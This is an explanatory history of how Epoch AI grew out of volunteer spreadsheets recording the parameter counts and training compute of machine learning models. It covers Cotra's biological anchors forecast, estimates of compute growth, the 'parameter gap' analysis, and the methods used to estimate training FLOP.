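# The origins of Epoch AI in volunteer spreadsheets of machine learning models, 2021 and 2022

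## What forecasters wanted to measure before 2021

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence and studies its trends. It began in 2021 as a spreadsheet in which volunteers recorded how many parameters notable machine learning models had, and later how much computation it took to train them. Epoch AI became an organization in 2022, with the mission of clarifying when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did.

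Forecasting work shaped the choice of what to record. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that treated the arrival date of transformative AI as a question about computing power. Anyone who wanted to check or improve her answer needed figures on past AI models, and very few were public.

### Parameters, data and compute

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. A computer sets their values, rather than a programmer. It runs the model on examples (the training data), measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters.

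All this adjusting is arithmetic, which can be counted in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training run, so it excludes the trial runs that developers make beforehand. FLOP/s means floating point operations per second, and it measures how fast a chip works rather than how much work it has done.

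OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post with a technical appendix, calculates the compute used to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Producing the output for one image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, each counted as two operations. Calculating the adjustments to the network took about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output, which triples the total. Multiplying these figures gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

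Ten years later PaLM, a Google language model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. That is roughly five million times as much. Researchers measure growth this large in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a factor of five million is about 6.7 OOMs.

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year has a fixed doubling time. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, it doubles twice, so its doubling time is six months. Fourfold growth is also 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tenfold growth gives 12 / 3.32, or about 3.6 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of only about 41% a year.

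OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as things that make models better, and tracked compute because the other two are hard to quantify. A more substantive reason to track compute is that it was plausibly a bottleneck in the past. Epoch AI noted that many of the designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute. People disagreed about whether compute would still be a bottleneck a decade or two later.

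### The biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked in which year a developer might be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative model", a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This is narrower than asking when transformative AI will arrive, which would be earlier if someone found a cheaper route than training one enormous model.

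The calculation has four inputs:

- the compute that training such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020
- the rate at which better algorithms lower that requirement
- the price of compute
- the amount that a developer will spend on one training run

For any given year, the first two give the compute the model needs, and the last two give the compute a developer can buy. The forecast for that year is the probability that the developer can buy enough.

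Most of the report concerns the first input. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She worked out six answers, the "biological anchors" of the title, and gave each a weight. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
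|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with brain-like processing power; feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
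| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. The estimates are rough. For the evolution anchor, for example, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

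The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them, and all three come from one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters. She calculated it from F, assuming that a transformative model would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as the largest existing networks, and got about 3 × 10¹⁴. The term in brackets is the number of data points needed for training, which grows with P. K and α are constants that she estimated from theory and from experiments on smaller models.

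H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. H may be a single word for a model that learns to write grammatical English, but it could be years for one that learns skills whose results take years to appear. The median rises about 300-fold from the short horizon to the medium, and about 300-fold again from the medium to the long. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

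She gave the other three inputs much less attention. The report itself has these central assumptions for them, as quoted and summarized by Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and by Epoch AI:

- Algorithms: the compute requirement halves every two to three years for most anchors. Cotra started from a study of image classifiers in which it had halved every 13 to 16 months. She lengthened the interval because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark, and nobody can yet do that for a transformative task.
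- Price: the cost of a given amount of compute halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after a fall of six orders of magnitude.
- Spending: the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. That sum then doubles every two years until it nears 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling that she took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

With these numbers the model gave a probability of about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, a little under 50% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median. (The date has not aged well: Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a largely admiring look back from 2026, calls a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible.)

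If algorithms improve at a rate in the middle of Cotra's range, the rates for the three lesser inputs together narrow the gap between affordable and necessary compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude would then take about ten years to close, or a little over seven if spending doubled every year instead of every two.

A later exercise found a much bigger effect. In 2022 a forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to estimate roughly the same three quantities. They expected spending to grow more slowly and prices to fall more slowly. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left the anchors unchanged, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

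Cotra acknowledged that she had put little work into these inputs. She had done very little research on algorithmic progress. On hardware prices, she had neither read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert, and she thought these figures were the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken". When she released the draft for comment, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many input parameters "aren't pinned down well".

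A dataset of past models could have improved only part of the forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution for the first input spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Most of that range comes from questions about brains, evolution and horizon length, which no list of published models can answer. There were records of price, algorithms and spending, but in 2020 hardly anyone had compiled them.

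### Three estimates of the growth in compute

The best-known part of that record was the growth of training compute, and by early 2021 the public evidence on it consisted of three short pieces of work. OpenAI's 2018 post was the first and by far the most influential. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the paper that later came out of the volunteers' spreadsheet, counts 15 systems in the post. They run from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017, two programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI fitted a line to these points and got a doubling time of 3.4 months. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold over the period, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase.

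The individual estimates were probably good enough. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small next to the 300,000-fold increase it reported. The selection of systems is more of a concern, because OpenAI picked results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. A trend line through those results describes the projects that used the most compute each year and may have little to do with what most researchers were doing.

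Other people still adopted the figure quickly. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, repeated it as 3.5 months, the number OpenAI first gave, and noted that the group had not verified the calculations. Cotra cited the trend in support of her projected $1 billion training run in 2025, so one of her inputs depended partly on those 15 points.

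People also disagreed about what the trend meant. OpenAI presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that one could just as easily read the data as a reason to expect very capable systems later. The growth rate itself gives some reason for doubt, because costs that rise this fast soon exceed available budgets. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years.

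In 2019 OpenAI extended the analysis backwards with 10 older papers and found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, in line with Moore's law. These estimates are much rougher, because old papers often omit hardware details and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Errors of that size hardly affect the slope over five decades of steady growth, but they make it harder to date when growth sped up.

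Almost three years after the original post, Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had broken around the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the largest run of that year, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

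A forecaster in 2021 could choose between a doubling time of 3.4 months and one of more than two years. Over the next five years, compute would grow about 200,000-fold at the first rate and less than 6-fold at the second. The fast rate looks impossible to sustain for that long. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, and 200,000 times that is at least $1 trillion, about what OpenAI gave as the world's yearly spending on hardware. Even if prices fell as fast as Cotra assumed, the cost would still be at least a quarter of that. But this doesn't mean growth had stopped. Lyzhov's case rested on a few record-setting runs over three years, and one large project could have overturned it.

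The three analyses together covered only 32 systems across six decades, so a single very large project could change the trend, as AlphaGo Zero did. It makes growth look steep near the end of OpenAI's series, and it is the peak from which Lyzhov measured the stall. If it was an ordinary point on the trend, growth really had collapsed after 2017, but if it was an outlier, it partly accounted for both the steep rise and the stall. Sevilla and colleagues later favored a version of the second view, with the largest models on a separate trend, but they first needed many more models of ordinary size for comparison.

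## The 2021 spreadsheet of parameter counts

That larger collection started as a spare-time project of Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, who went through machine learning papers and wrote down figures from each. Sevilla had begun a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, and pandemic restrictions were keeping him at home. Villalobos knew him from Spain. According to *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), Villalobos was in the audience when Sevilla, then a first-year university student, gave a talk on rationality and AI at his old high school.

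In *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview, Sevilla told Filan (2024) that he was frustrated by how few numbers people used when discussing AI progress, and that he and his collaborator began with about a hundred important papers. In both accounts, which date from 2024, the pair recorded training resources as well as or instead of model size. The accounts probably combine two stages, because Sevilla's posts from 2021 describe a list of parameter counts and mention compute and dataset size only as things he hoped to add.

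### The call for volunteers

Sevilla first asked the public for help in the first half of 2021, on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI forecasting write. The request came after the January release of Switch, a Google model already on the list, and before the finished dataset came out in June. For each entry, he wanted a reference, the domain, the main task, the publication date, and the parameter count, with enough explanation for someone else to check the count.

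Volunteers would give one hour a week. The target was one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main domain, or 63 systems for language, vision and games. The list already had more than 100 entries, so the aim was presumably to fill in years with few entries.

Volunteers needed only one skill, which was to work out the parameter count of a convolutional neural network from a description of its design. These networks, long the standard choice for images, slide small grids of numbers called filters across a picture. The number of parameters in one such layer is:

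(filter height × filter width × input channels + 1) × number of filters

A paper that doesn't state its model's total number of parameters usually describes the layers, so a volunteer can calculate the total. The first layer of AlexNet, for example, has 96 filters, each 11 pixels by 11, and reads three color channels, so it has (11 × 11 × 3 + 1) × 96 = 34,944 parameters. The 1 counts a constant that the network adds to each filter's output. Adding up all the layers gives about 60 million parameters.

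By June, Juan Felipe Cerón had joined as a third coauthor. On June 19, 2021, the three published their dataset with a post that is now on Epoch AI's website as *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. As far as they knew, the dataset was the biggest public one of its kind.

The project had very few resources. Sevilla had a Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant from the European Commission, but it was for his doctorate, which according to his CV was on explainability in Bayesian networks, a type of probability model. He and his coauthors thanked the Spanish branch of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, for creating a space where such projects could start. They also thanked Girish Sastry for advice at the beginning. Sastry had already done this kind of work as the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 extension of its compute analysis to older papers.

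They had taken the figures by hand from hundreds of technical papers, and thought it quite likely that some were wrong. They offered readers $5 for every mistake they found or system they added, up to a total of $600.

Sevilla made a second call for volunteers in a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum on July 1, 2021. This time he asked people to come to weekly meetings, read the papers he assigned them and enter the details in a spreadsheet. He recommended it as a first project for anyone interested in machine learning. The acknowledgments in Epoch AI's shared copy of the spreadsheet now list at least twelve people, beginning with Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón. Henshall writes that Sevilla paused his PhD and then called for volunteers, but Sevilla's CV puts the pause in 2022, after both calls.

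### Why parameters, and which models

Sevilla never thought that parameter count was the most important thing to know about a model. It was easy to find, and there was good evidence that it mattered. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws for language models, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and its compute. For size, the law is approximately:

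L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, N is the number of parameters, and N₀ is a constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, as long as data and compute don't limit the model. The three hoped that a long enough record of model sizes would let forecasters begin to separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to bigger models.

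They included systems they judged notable, which they admitted was subjective. They looked for papers with more than 1,000 citations, papers that had won a best-paper award or something similar, and papers that later work cited as seminal. In the first call, Sevilla had also mentioned improvements of more than 10% over the previous best result. When a paper presented a model in several sizes, they usually recorded the main version or the largest one.

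Their post lists many biases in the spreadsheet. It had more academic papers than commercial systems, more recent papers than old ones, and almost nothing in languages other than English. Vision, language and games were well covered, while speech recognition, recommender systems and self-driving cars were not. They also favored systems they found interesting.

Most of this leaves gaps in the data without obviously distorting the trend, but one bias could distort it. They tended to include papers that stated a parameter count, and especially papers about how large a model could get. A paper from 2020 had barely had time to collect 1,000 citations, so new models were probably more likely than old ones to be included because of their size. That would make growth look faster toward the end of the series.

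### The June 2021 results

The dataset covered 139 systems, only 25 of them from before 2000. Model size doubled roughly every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until sometime between 2016 and 2018, after which language models grew much faster. The largest system was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters. Game-playing systems were surprisingly small, even smaller than vision systems.

Language models were comparatively large well before deep learning. The number of parameters in a statistical translation system such as Hiero, from 2005, grows with its vocabulary, as it does in Word2Vec, a 2013 method that represents each word as a list of numbers.

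The post gives two different figures for the new doubling time of language model size. In the summary it is 4 to 8 months, or 2.8-fold to 8-fold growth a year. Further down it is 3 to 5 months, or 5.3-fold to 16-fold growth a year.

The comments suggest why the two ranges differ. A reader noticed that the trend lines seemed to follow the biggest recent models too closely. Sevilla replied that the charting software fitted an exponential curve to the raw parameter counts, instead of a straight line to their logarithms. On the raw scale, a 10% error on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, is 17.5 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of GPT-2, so a few giant models determine the curve's path. The team later corrected the graphs and updated what they called their eyeball estimates. The 3-to-5-month range is probably the corrected one, since they describe it as an eyeball estimate,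 and the 4-to-8-month range is left over from before the correction.

Another reader asked for a trend line through only the record-setting models, because forecasters care more about how big the largest model will be in a given year than about the average. Sevilla liked the idea but warned that a single early outlier could completely change the result. AlphaGo Zero had caused this problem in the estimates of compute growth.

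### Was deep learning a continuation of earlier trends?

The post's most ambitious claim concerns 2011 and 2012, when neural networks with many layers began to beat other methods at recognizing images. The three found no jump in model size in any domain at that time. They took this as weak evidence that deep learning was less a new paradigm than a continuation of old trends, in which neural networks had improved steadily until they overtook other methods.

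The inference is weaker than it looks because model size is an input. If results suddenly improved while size stayed on its old trend, size wouldn't explain the improvement, and a better algorithm would become a more likely explanation. Size would also follow a smooth trend if neural networks had simply caught up, as the three believed. Deciding between these explanations would require data on how well the systems performed and how much compute they used, and the spreadsheet had neither.

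Parameter counts are also a poor guide to compute in convolutional networks, the kind that mattered in 2012. The filters in AlexNet's first layer hold about 0.06% of the network's parameters, but the network applies them at 3,025 positions per image. That takes about 105 million multiply-and-add pairs, or roughly 14% of all its arithmetic. A later layer, in which every output depends on every input, has about 38 million parameters, well over half the total, but does only 5% of the arithmetic. Researchers could therefore switch to convolutional networks and use far more compute without much change in parameter counts. One commenter made this point about vision in particular. Another thought that the field's reliance on ImageNet, a single fixed set of images, might have capped the useful size of a network. The compute figures that the group collected later do show growth speeding up around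 2010.

The acceleration in language is open to a similar doubt. Sevilla and his coauthors thought the returns to making models bigger must have increased. A commenter offered the simpler explanation that the biggest experiments had moved from vision (2012 to 2015) to games (2015 to 2019) and then to language. Game-playing systems use a very large amount of compute per parameter. AlphaZero had fewer parameters than AlexNet but needed almost five orders of magnitude more compute, largely because it had to generate its own training games. With 800 evaluations of the network per move and about 200 moves per game, a single game required about 160,000 evaluations. If the biggest experiments were in games for four years and then in language, the largest parameter counts would stall and then rise sharply, even if compute grew steadily throughout.

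There is also very little reliable data behind the earlier trend that supposedly continued. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) re-analyzed a larger version of the dataset and warned that it was reliable only for the last decade, because 80% of the points fell after 2010.

### The objection to counting parameters

Some readers doubted that parameters were worth counting. After the first call, a commenter pointed out that two Google models on the list, GShard and Switch, were visible outliers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that passes each piece of input to only one or a few of them. Adding experts increases the parameter count but adds almost no arithmetic for each input.

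The commenter roughly estimated that Switch had perhaps 1.3 trillion parameters and used maybe 20 billion of them on a given input, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and used nearly all of them on every input. Switch was therefore more than seven times as big as GPT-3 by total parameters, but about a ninth of the size by parameters used per input. These were guesses, but the ranking would still reverse between the two measures even if they were off by a factor of several.

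The commenter extended the objection to embeddings, the tables in which a model looks up a list of numbers for each word. A table can have billions of parameters, but for any sentence the model uses only the rows for the words in it. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out of N, the parameter count in their scaling law, so the spreadsheet's counts weren't quite the ones the law uses.

Sevilla replied that this made sense, and asked whether Switch's parameters were "weaker" because of lower numerical precision or because most of them sat idle. The commenter answered that it was because most sat idle. Sevilla also asked what categories of parameter would be useful to record. The commenter suggested plotting models by FLOP, or by training FLOP per parameter.

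In June the team kept these models in the dataset and added a caveat that parameter counts are hardly comparable across domains or designs. That compromise was reasonable for a chart spanning 70 years, where a tenfold difference in a model's count doesn't matter much, but it is less reasonable for short periods. In the 2022 re-analysis, the largest language models seemed to be shrinking over time, but the decline disappeared when Villalobos and colleagues removed just Switch and GShard.

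Counting only the active parameters doesn't fully solve the problem. Epoch AI later explained that a mixture-of-experts model is more efficient to run than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, but less efficient than an ordinary model with the same number of active ones. People still want the simple count. *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), a data page on the website Our World in Data, still charted it from Epoch's figures in April 2026.

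### The parameter gap

By July 2022 the dataset had grown to 238 models, and the team fitted proper regressions to it. Villalobos and colleagues summarized the results.

| Models | Number | Growth (OOMs a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39.7 months |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.0 months |
| 2018 to 2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8.0 months |
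| 2018 to 2022, 70 billion parameters or more | 27 | No clear trend | None |

Later analysis also found an acceleration around 2018. Its doubling time for the earlier period is about twice the 2021 estimate, probably because it starts in 1952 rather than 2000. The trend for all models after 2018 accounts for only 31% of the variation in log size.

The team split the models from 2020 onward into two groups because the dataset had many with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. Derek Jones had noticed the gap in March 2022, in *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models*.

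Villalobos and colleagues tested whether it could be chance. They assumed that model size follows an exponential trend with random noise:

log(s) = βt + ε

Here s is the size, t the year, β the slope of the trend and ε the noise. They fitted this equation to the data and ran 10,000 simulations, each with 238 models on the real publication dates. In each simulation they measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000.

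The gap was probably real, but the evidence for it was a good deal weaker than the 1-in-100,000 figure implies. Counting cases in 10,000 simulations can't measure a probability that small, so the figure must rest on some extrapolation. The simulation also seems to use a single trend for the whole period since the 1950s, which the team's own regressions contradict, and a bad model of the trend can make ordinary data look improbable. When the team repeated the test on language models alone, the probability was 2%.

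Their selection criteria also left few models in part of the size range. They recorded only the largest model in each paper, which excluded a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic wasn't notable enough to qualify. Recording only the largest models doesn't fully explain the shortage, because it remains odd that almost no team's largest model was this size.

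Jones attributed the gap to hardware, assuming that the models above it ran on purpose-built supercomputers, which have the memory for more parameters. Villalobos and colleagues rejected this explanation because they found that most of those models had been trained on chips that anyone could rent in the cloud. They also did not think that the gap simply divided rich laboratories from poor ones, since the rich laboratories had also produced many of the small models and, like the others, had skipped the middle range.

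The team took memory limits more seriously. During training, a chip has to hold each parameter along with several other numbers that the training procedure needs, so a single chip of the time could handle only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A machine with 8 or 16 chips could handle up to about 20 billion. Beyond that, developers had to split the model across several machines, which took a lot of engineering. Since a model of 30 billion parameters and one of 100 billion both needed this work, the larger model justified it better. But the developers the team contacted didn't mention this as a major factor in their decisions.

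Memory also matters when people use a finished model. One chip could run a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion. EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Other groups with similar goals still built models with about 175 billion parameters.

Villalobos and colleagues thought competition with GPT-3 was the best-supported explanation for the gap in model sizes. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, so a developer who wanted the best results in language generation had to build a model at least as large or find a better method. Developers with other goals, such as Arabic text or a new training technique, could keep their models small and cheap. The models on either side of the gap mostly fit this pattern. But Word2Vec had been a similar jump and no gap followed, and the team wasn't confident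 that competition fully explained the gap.

"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" predicted that the gap, a range of model sizes with few language models in it, would disappear within a couple of years. It was already closing. The gap initially spanned a full order of magnitude, and Google's FLAN narrowed it to 0.91 orders of magnitude in 2021. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, narrowed it to 0.54.

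The prediction soon came true. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon followed in May. The way the gap closed fits the competition explanation fairly well. LLaMA's developers followed Chinchilla in training smaller models on much more text, and their 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so developers no longer needed 175 billion parameters to compete with GPT-3. The same result counts against another of the team's predictions, that after a sudden jump in size smaller models would stop competing at the same tasks. This applies only to models of known size, and by 2024, as Sevilla told Filan, the leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share details about theirs.

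## From parameter counts to estimates of training compute

One of the readers who objected to parameter counts had suggested plotting models by training FLOP, and by early 2022 the spreadsheet had a column for it. Filling it in took far more guesswork than recording parameter counts, because compute also depends on how much data the network processed and how many times, and most papers didn't give a total. Villalobos and colleagues noted that estimates of training compute are less certain than parameter counts.

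The group took the two methods for estimating training compute that OpenAI had used in its 2018 post, worked out the details, and published them as a guide in January 2022. One method counts the operations the network performs. The other estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran.

### New volunteers and borrowed lists

Henshall writes that the people who answered Sevilla's call for volunteers became the first staff of Epoch AI. Lennart Heim did part of the work on a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in the summer of 2021, and by February 2022 he was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Marius Hobbhahn was at the University of Tübingen, Tamay Besiroglu at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anson Ho at the University of St Andrews. These four wrote the guide with Sevilla and Villalobos. Matthew Burtell and Amogh Nanjajjar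 joined them in compiling the dataset, and Jean-Stanislas Denain helped gather figures on chips.

Besiroglu later explained the attraction on *Epoch After Hours*, an Epoch AI podcast. He recalled that academics were carefully studying questions that seemed parochial to him, while people who cared about the big picture argued loosely from analogies with evolution or the brain. He wanted to study the big picture rigorously, using existing research.

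The team also borrowed parts of three existing lists, with permission. The Akronomicon, run by the company LightOn, was a leaderboard of very large models. AI Tracker recorded what recent models could do, and Computer Progress collected the performance and training compute of models on common benchmarks. Borrowing from these lists must have saved a good deal of reading, but a leaderboard of very large models is a biased source, since it adds the largest recent models without the ordinary ones published alongside them. Sevilla and colleagues wrote the reasoning behind every estimate in its spreadsheet cell so that readers could check it, though few readers suggested corrections.

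### Counting operations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommended counting operations whenever a paper described the network and its training data well enough. The formula is:

Training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A connection passes a number from one artificial neuron to another. The network multiplies that number by a weight, a kind of parameter, and adds the result to a running sum. The multiplication and the addition count as one FLOP each, which is where the 2 comes from.

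A layer that links 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million connections and takes two million FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per connection. The constants and the simple function that each neuron applies to its sum add only about 2,000 more, which is too little to matter. Some software counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. The team counted them as two because chip makers do so when they state chip speeds, and mixing the conventions would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

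The formula uses the number of connections rather than parameters because the two can differ greatly. AlexNet's first convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so estimating its arithmetic as twice the parameter count would give a figure 3,000 times too low. Embedding tables have many parameters but require no arithmetic, so the same estimate would be too high.

The original guide's most serious mistake also concerns convolutional layers. Each output of such a layer depends on a small window of the image, but the guide's formula connected it to every pixel. In one worked example, a network applies 5 by 5 filters to images of 400 by 400 pixels. The guide's formula gives about 10¹² FLOP per image for the convolutional layer. Counting only the connections within each window gives 1.6 × 10⁸, which is 6,400 times less, and lowers the estimate for the whole training run from 7.9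 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10¹⁶.

The team has corrected this only in part. The web version, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, has the right formula in its table of layers but keeps the old result in the worked example. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the current documentation, still has the old formula. The mistake probably didn't distort many entries in the dataset, because an image network with a compute estimate several hundred times higher than its neighbors' would have been hard to miss.

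The formula includes a factor of 3 because a forward and a backward pass together take about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. In the forward pass, the network calculates its output for an example. In the backward pass, the computer makes two calculations for each layer. It finds how the error would change if each weight changed, which tells it how to adjust the weights. It also finds how the error would change if each of the layer's inputs changed, which it needs in order to repeat the procedure on the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many.

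Two things change the 2:1 ratio of backward to forward operations. The first layer has no layer before it, so the computer can skip the second calculation there. The computer must also update the weights, which takes two FLOP per weight with the simplest procedure. It does this once per batch, a group of examples that it processes together, so these operations matter only if batches are small. Hobbhahn and Sevilla worked out the resulting ratios in a 2021 post that is now on Epoch AI's website.

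| Layers with most of the arithmetic | Large batches, or mostly convolution | Small batches and little convolution |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Other layers | 2:1 | 3:1 |

Almost all modern networks have many layers and train on large batches, so the ratio is normally 2:1. More elaborate methods of updating the weights hardly change it. Adam, a popular method, takes about 18 FLOP per weight for each batch. In a batch of 25,000 words, the forward and backward passes take about 150,000 FLOP per weight, so Adam adds roughly 0.01%.

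Hobbhahn then tested the theory on small networks with a profiler, a program that records the operations a chip performs. As the batches grew, the ratio fell toward 1:1 in a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer, and from near 3:1 toward 2:1 in a network with nearly all its weights in later layers. Batch size made no visible difference in a convolutional network, but adding layers to a shallow convolutional network raised the ratio from well below 2:1 to about 2:1.

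These results match the theory, but they aren't a fully independent test, because the profiler made mistakes and the two had corrected its counts according to what they thought the right counts were. The better evidence is that the ratio moved in the predicted direction each time they changed a network. The derivation is in any case close to plain bookkeeping. (Two appendices of the guide multiply by 3.5 instead of 3, apparently a remnant of an earlier estimate, but this changes the result by only 17%.)

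### The formula for language models

The formula is simpler for a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses each parameter once per token. The number of connections is then the number of parameters, N, and training examples times epochs is the number of tokens the model processes in training, D:

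Training compute ≈ 2 × 3 × N × D = 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues had already arrived at this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The match doesn't confirm the rule, because OpenAI used the same rule with a slightly more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. The paper also gives the figure as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

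The rule leaves out part of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the passage. OpenAI ignored this part because it usually made up less than 10% of the total. Under Kaplan and colleagues' more detailed formula, including it raises the estimate by a fraction of about L / 12d, where L is the length of the passage in tokens and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For GPT-3, with an L of 2,048 and a d of 12,288, the increase is about 1.4%. For a model with the same d trained on passages of 100,000 tokens, it would be about two-thirds.

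For more complicated networks, the team added up the operations layer by layer, which leaves more room for error. The guide does this for the Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow, and gets 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for a forward pass and 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for all of training. This calculation seems to contain another error, an input size of 64 for the attention layers. The Transformer represents each token with 1,024 numbers, and every part of an attention layer takes all of them as input. Using 1,024 instead raises both results by about a third.

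The rule also resolves the objection about mixture-of-experts models, because N counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses the method to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Trinity Large. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them per token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using the total parameter count would make the estimate about 30 times too high. Switch and GShard are therefore much less of a problem on a chart of compute than on a chart of model sizes.

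Estimates for reinforcement learning need extra terms. The model tries something, receives a score, and learns from it, so the estimate has to include the compute used for the attempts as well as for the learning. In AlphaZero's case, the attempts used nearly all of the compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a way to count both for language models. Writing an answer takes a forward pass for each token, or 2N, and learning from the answer takes the usual 6N, for a total of 8N per token. If the developer also runs a second copy of the model for comparison, the total is 10N.

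### Working from chips and time

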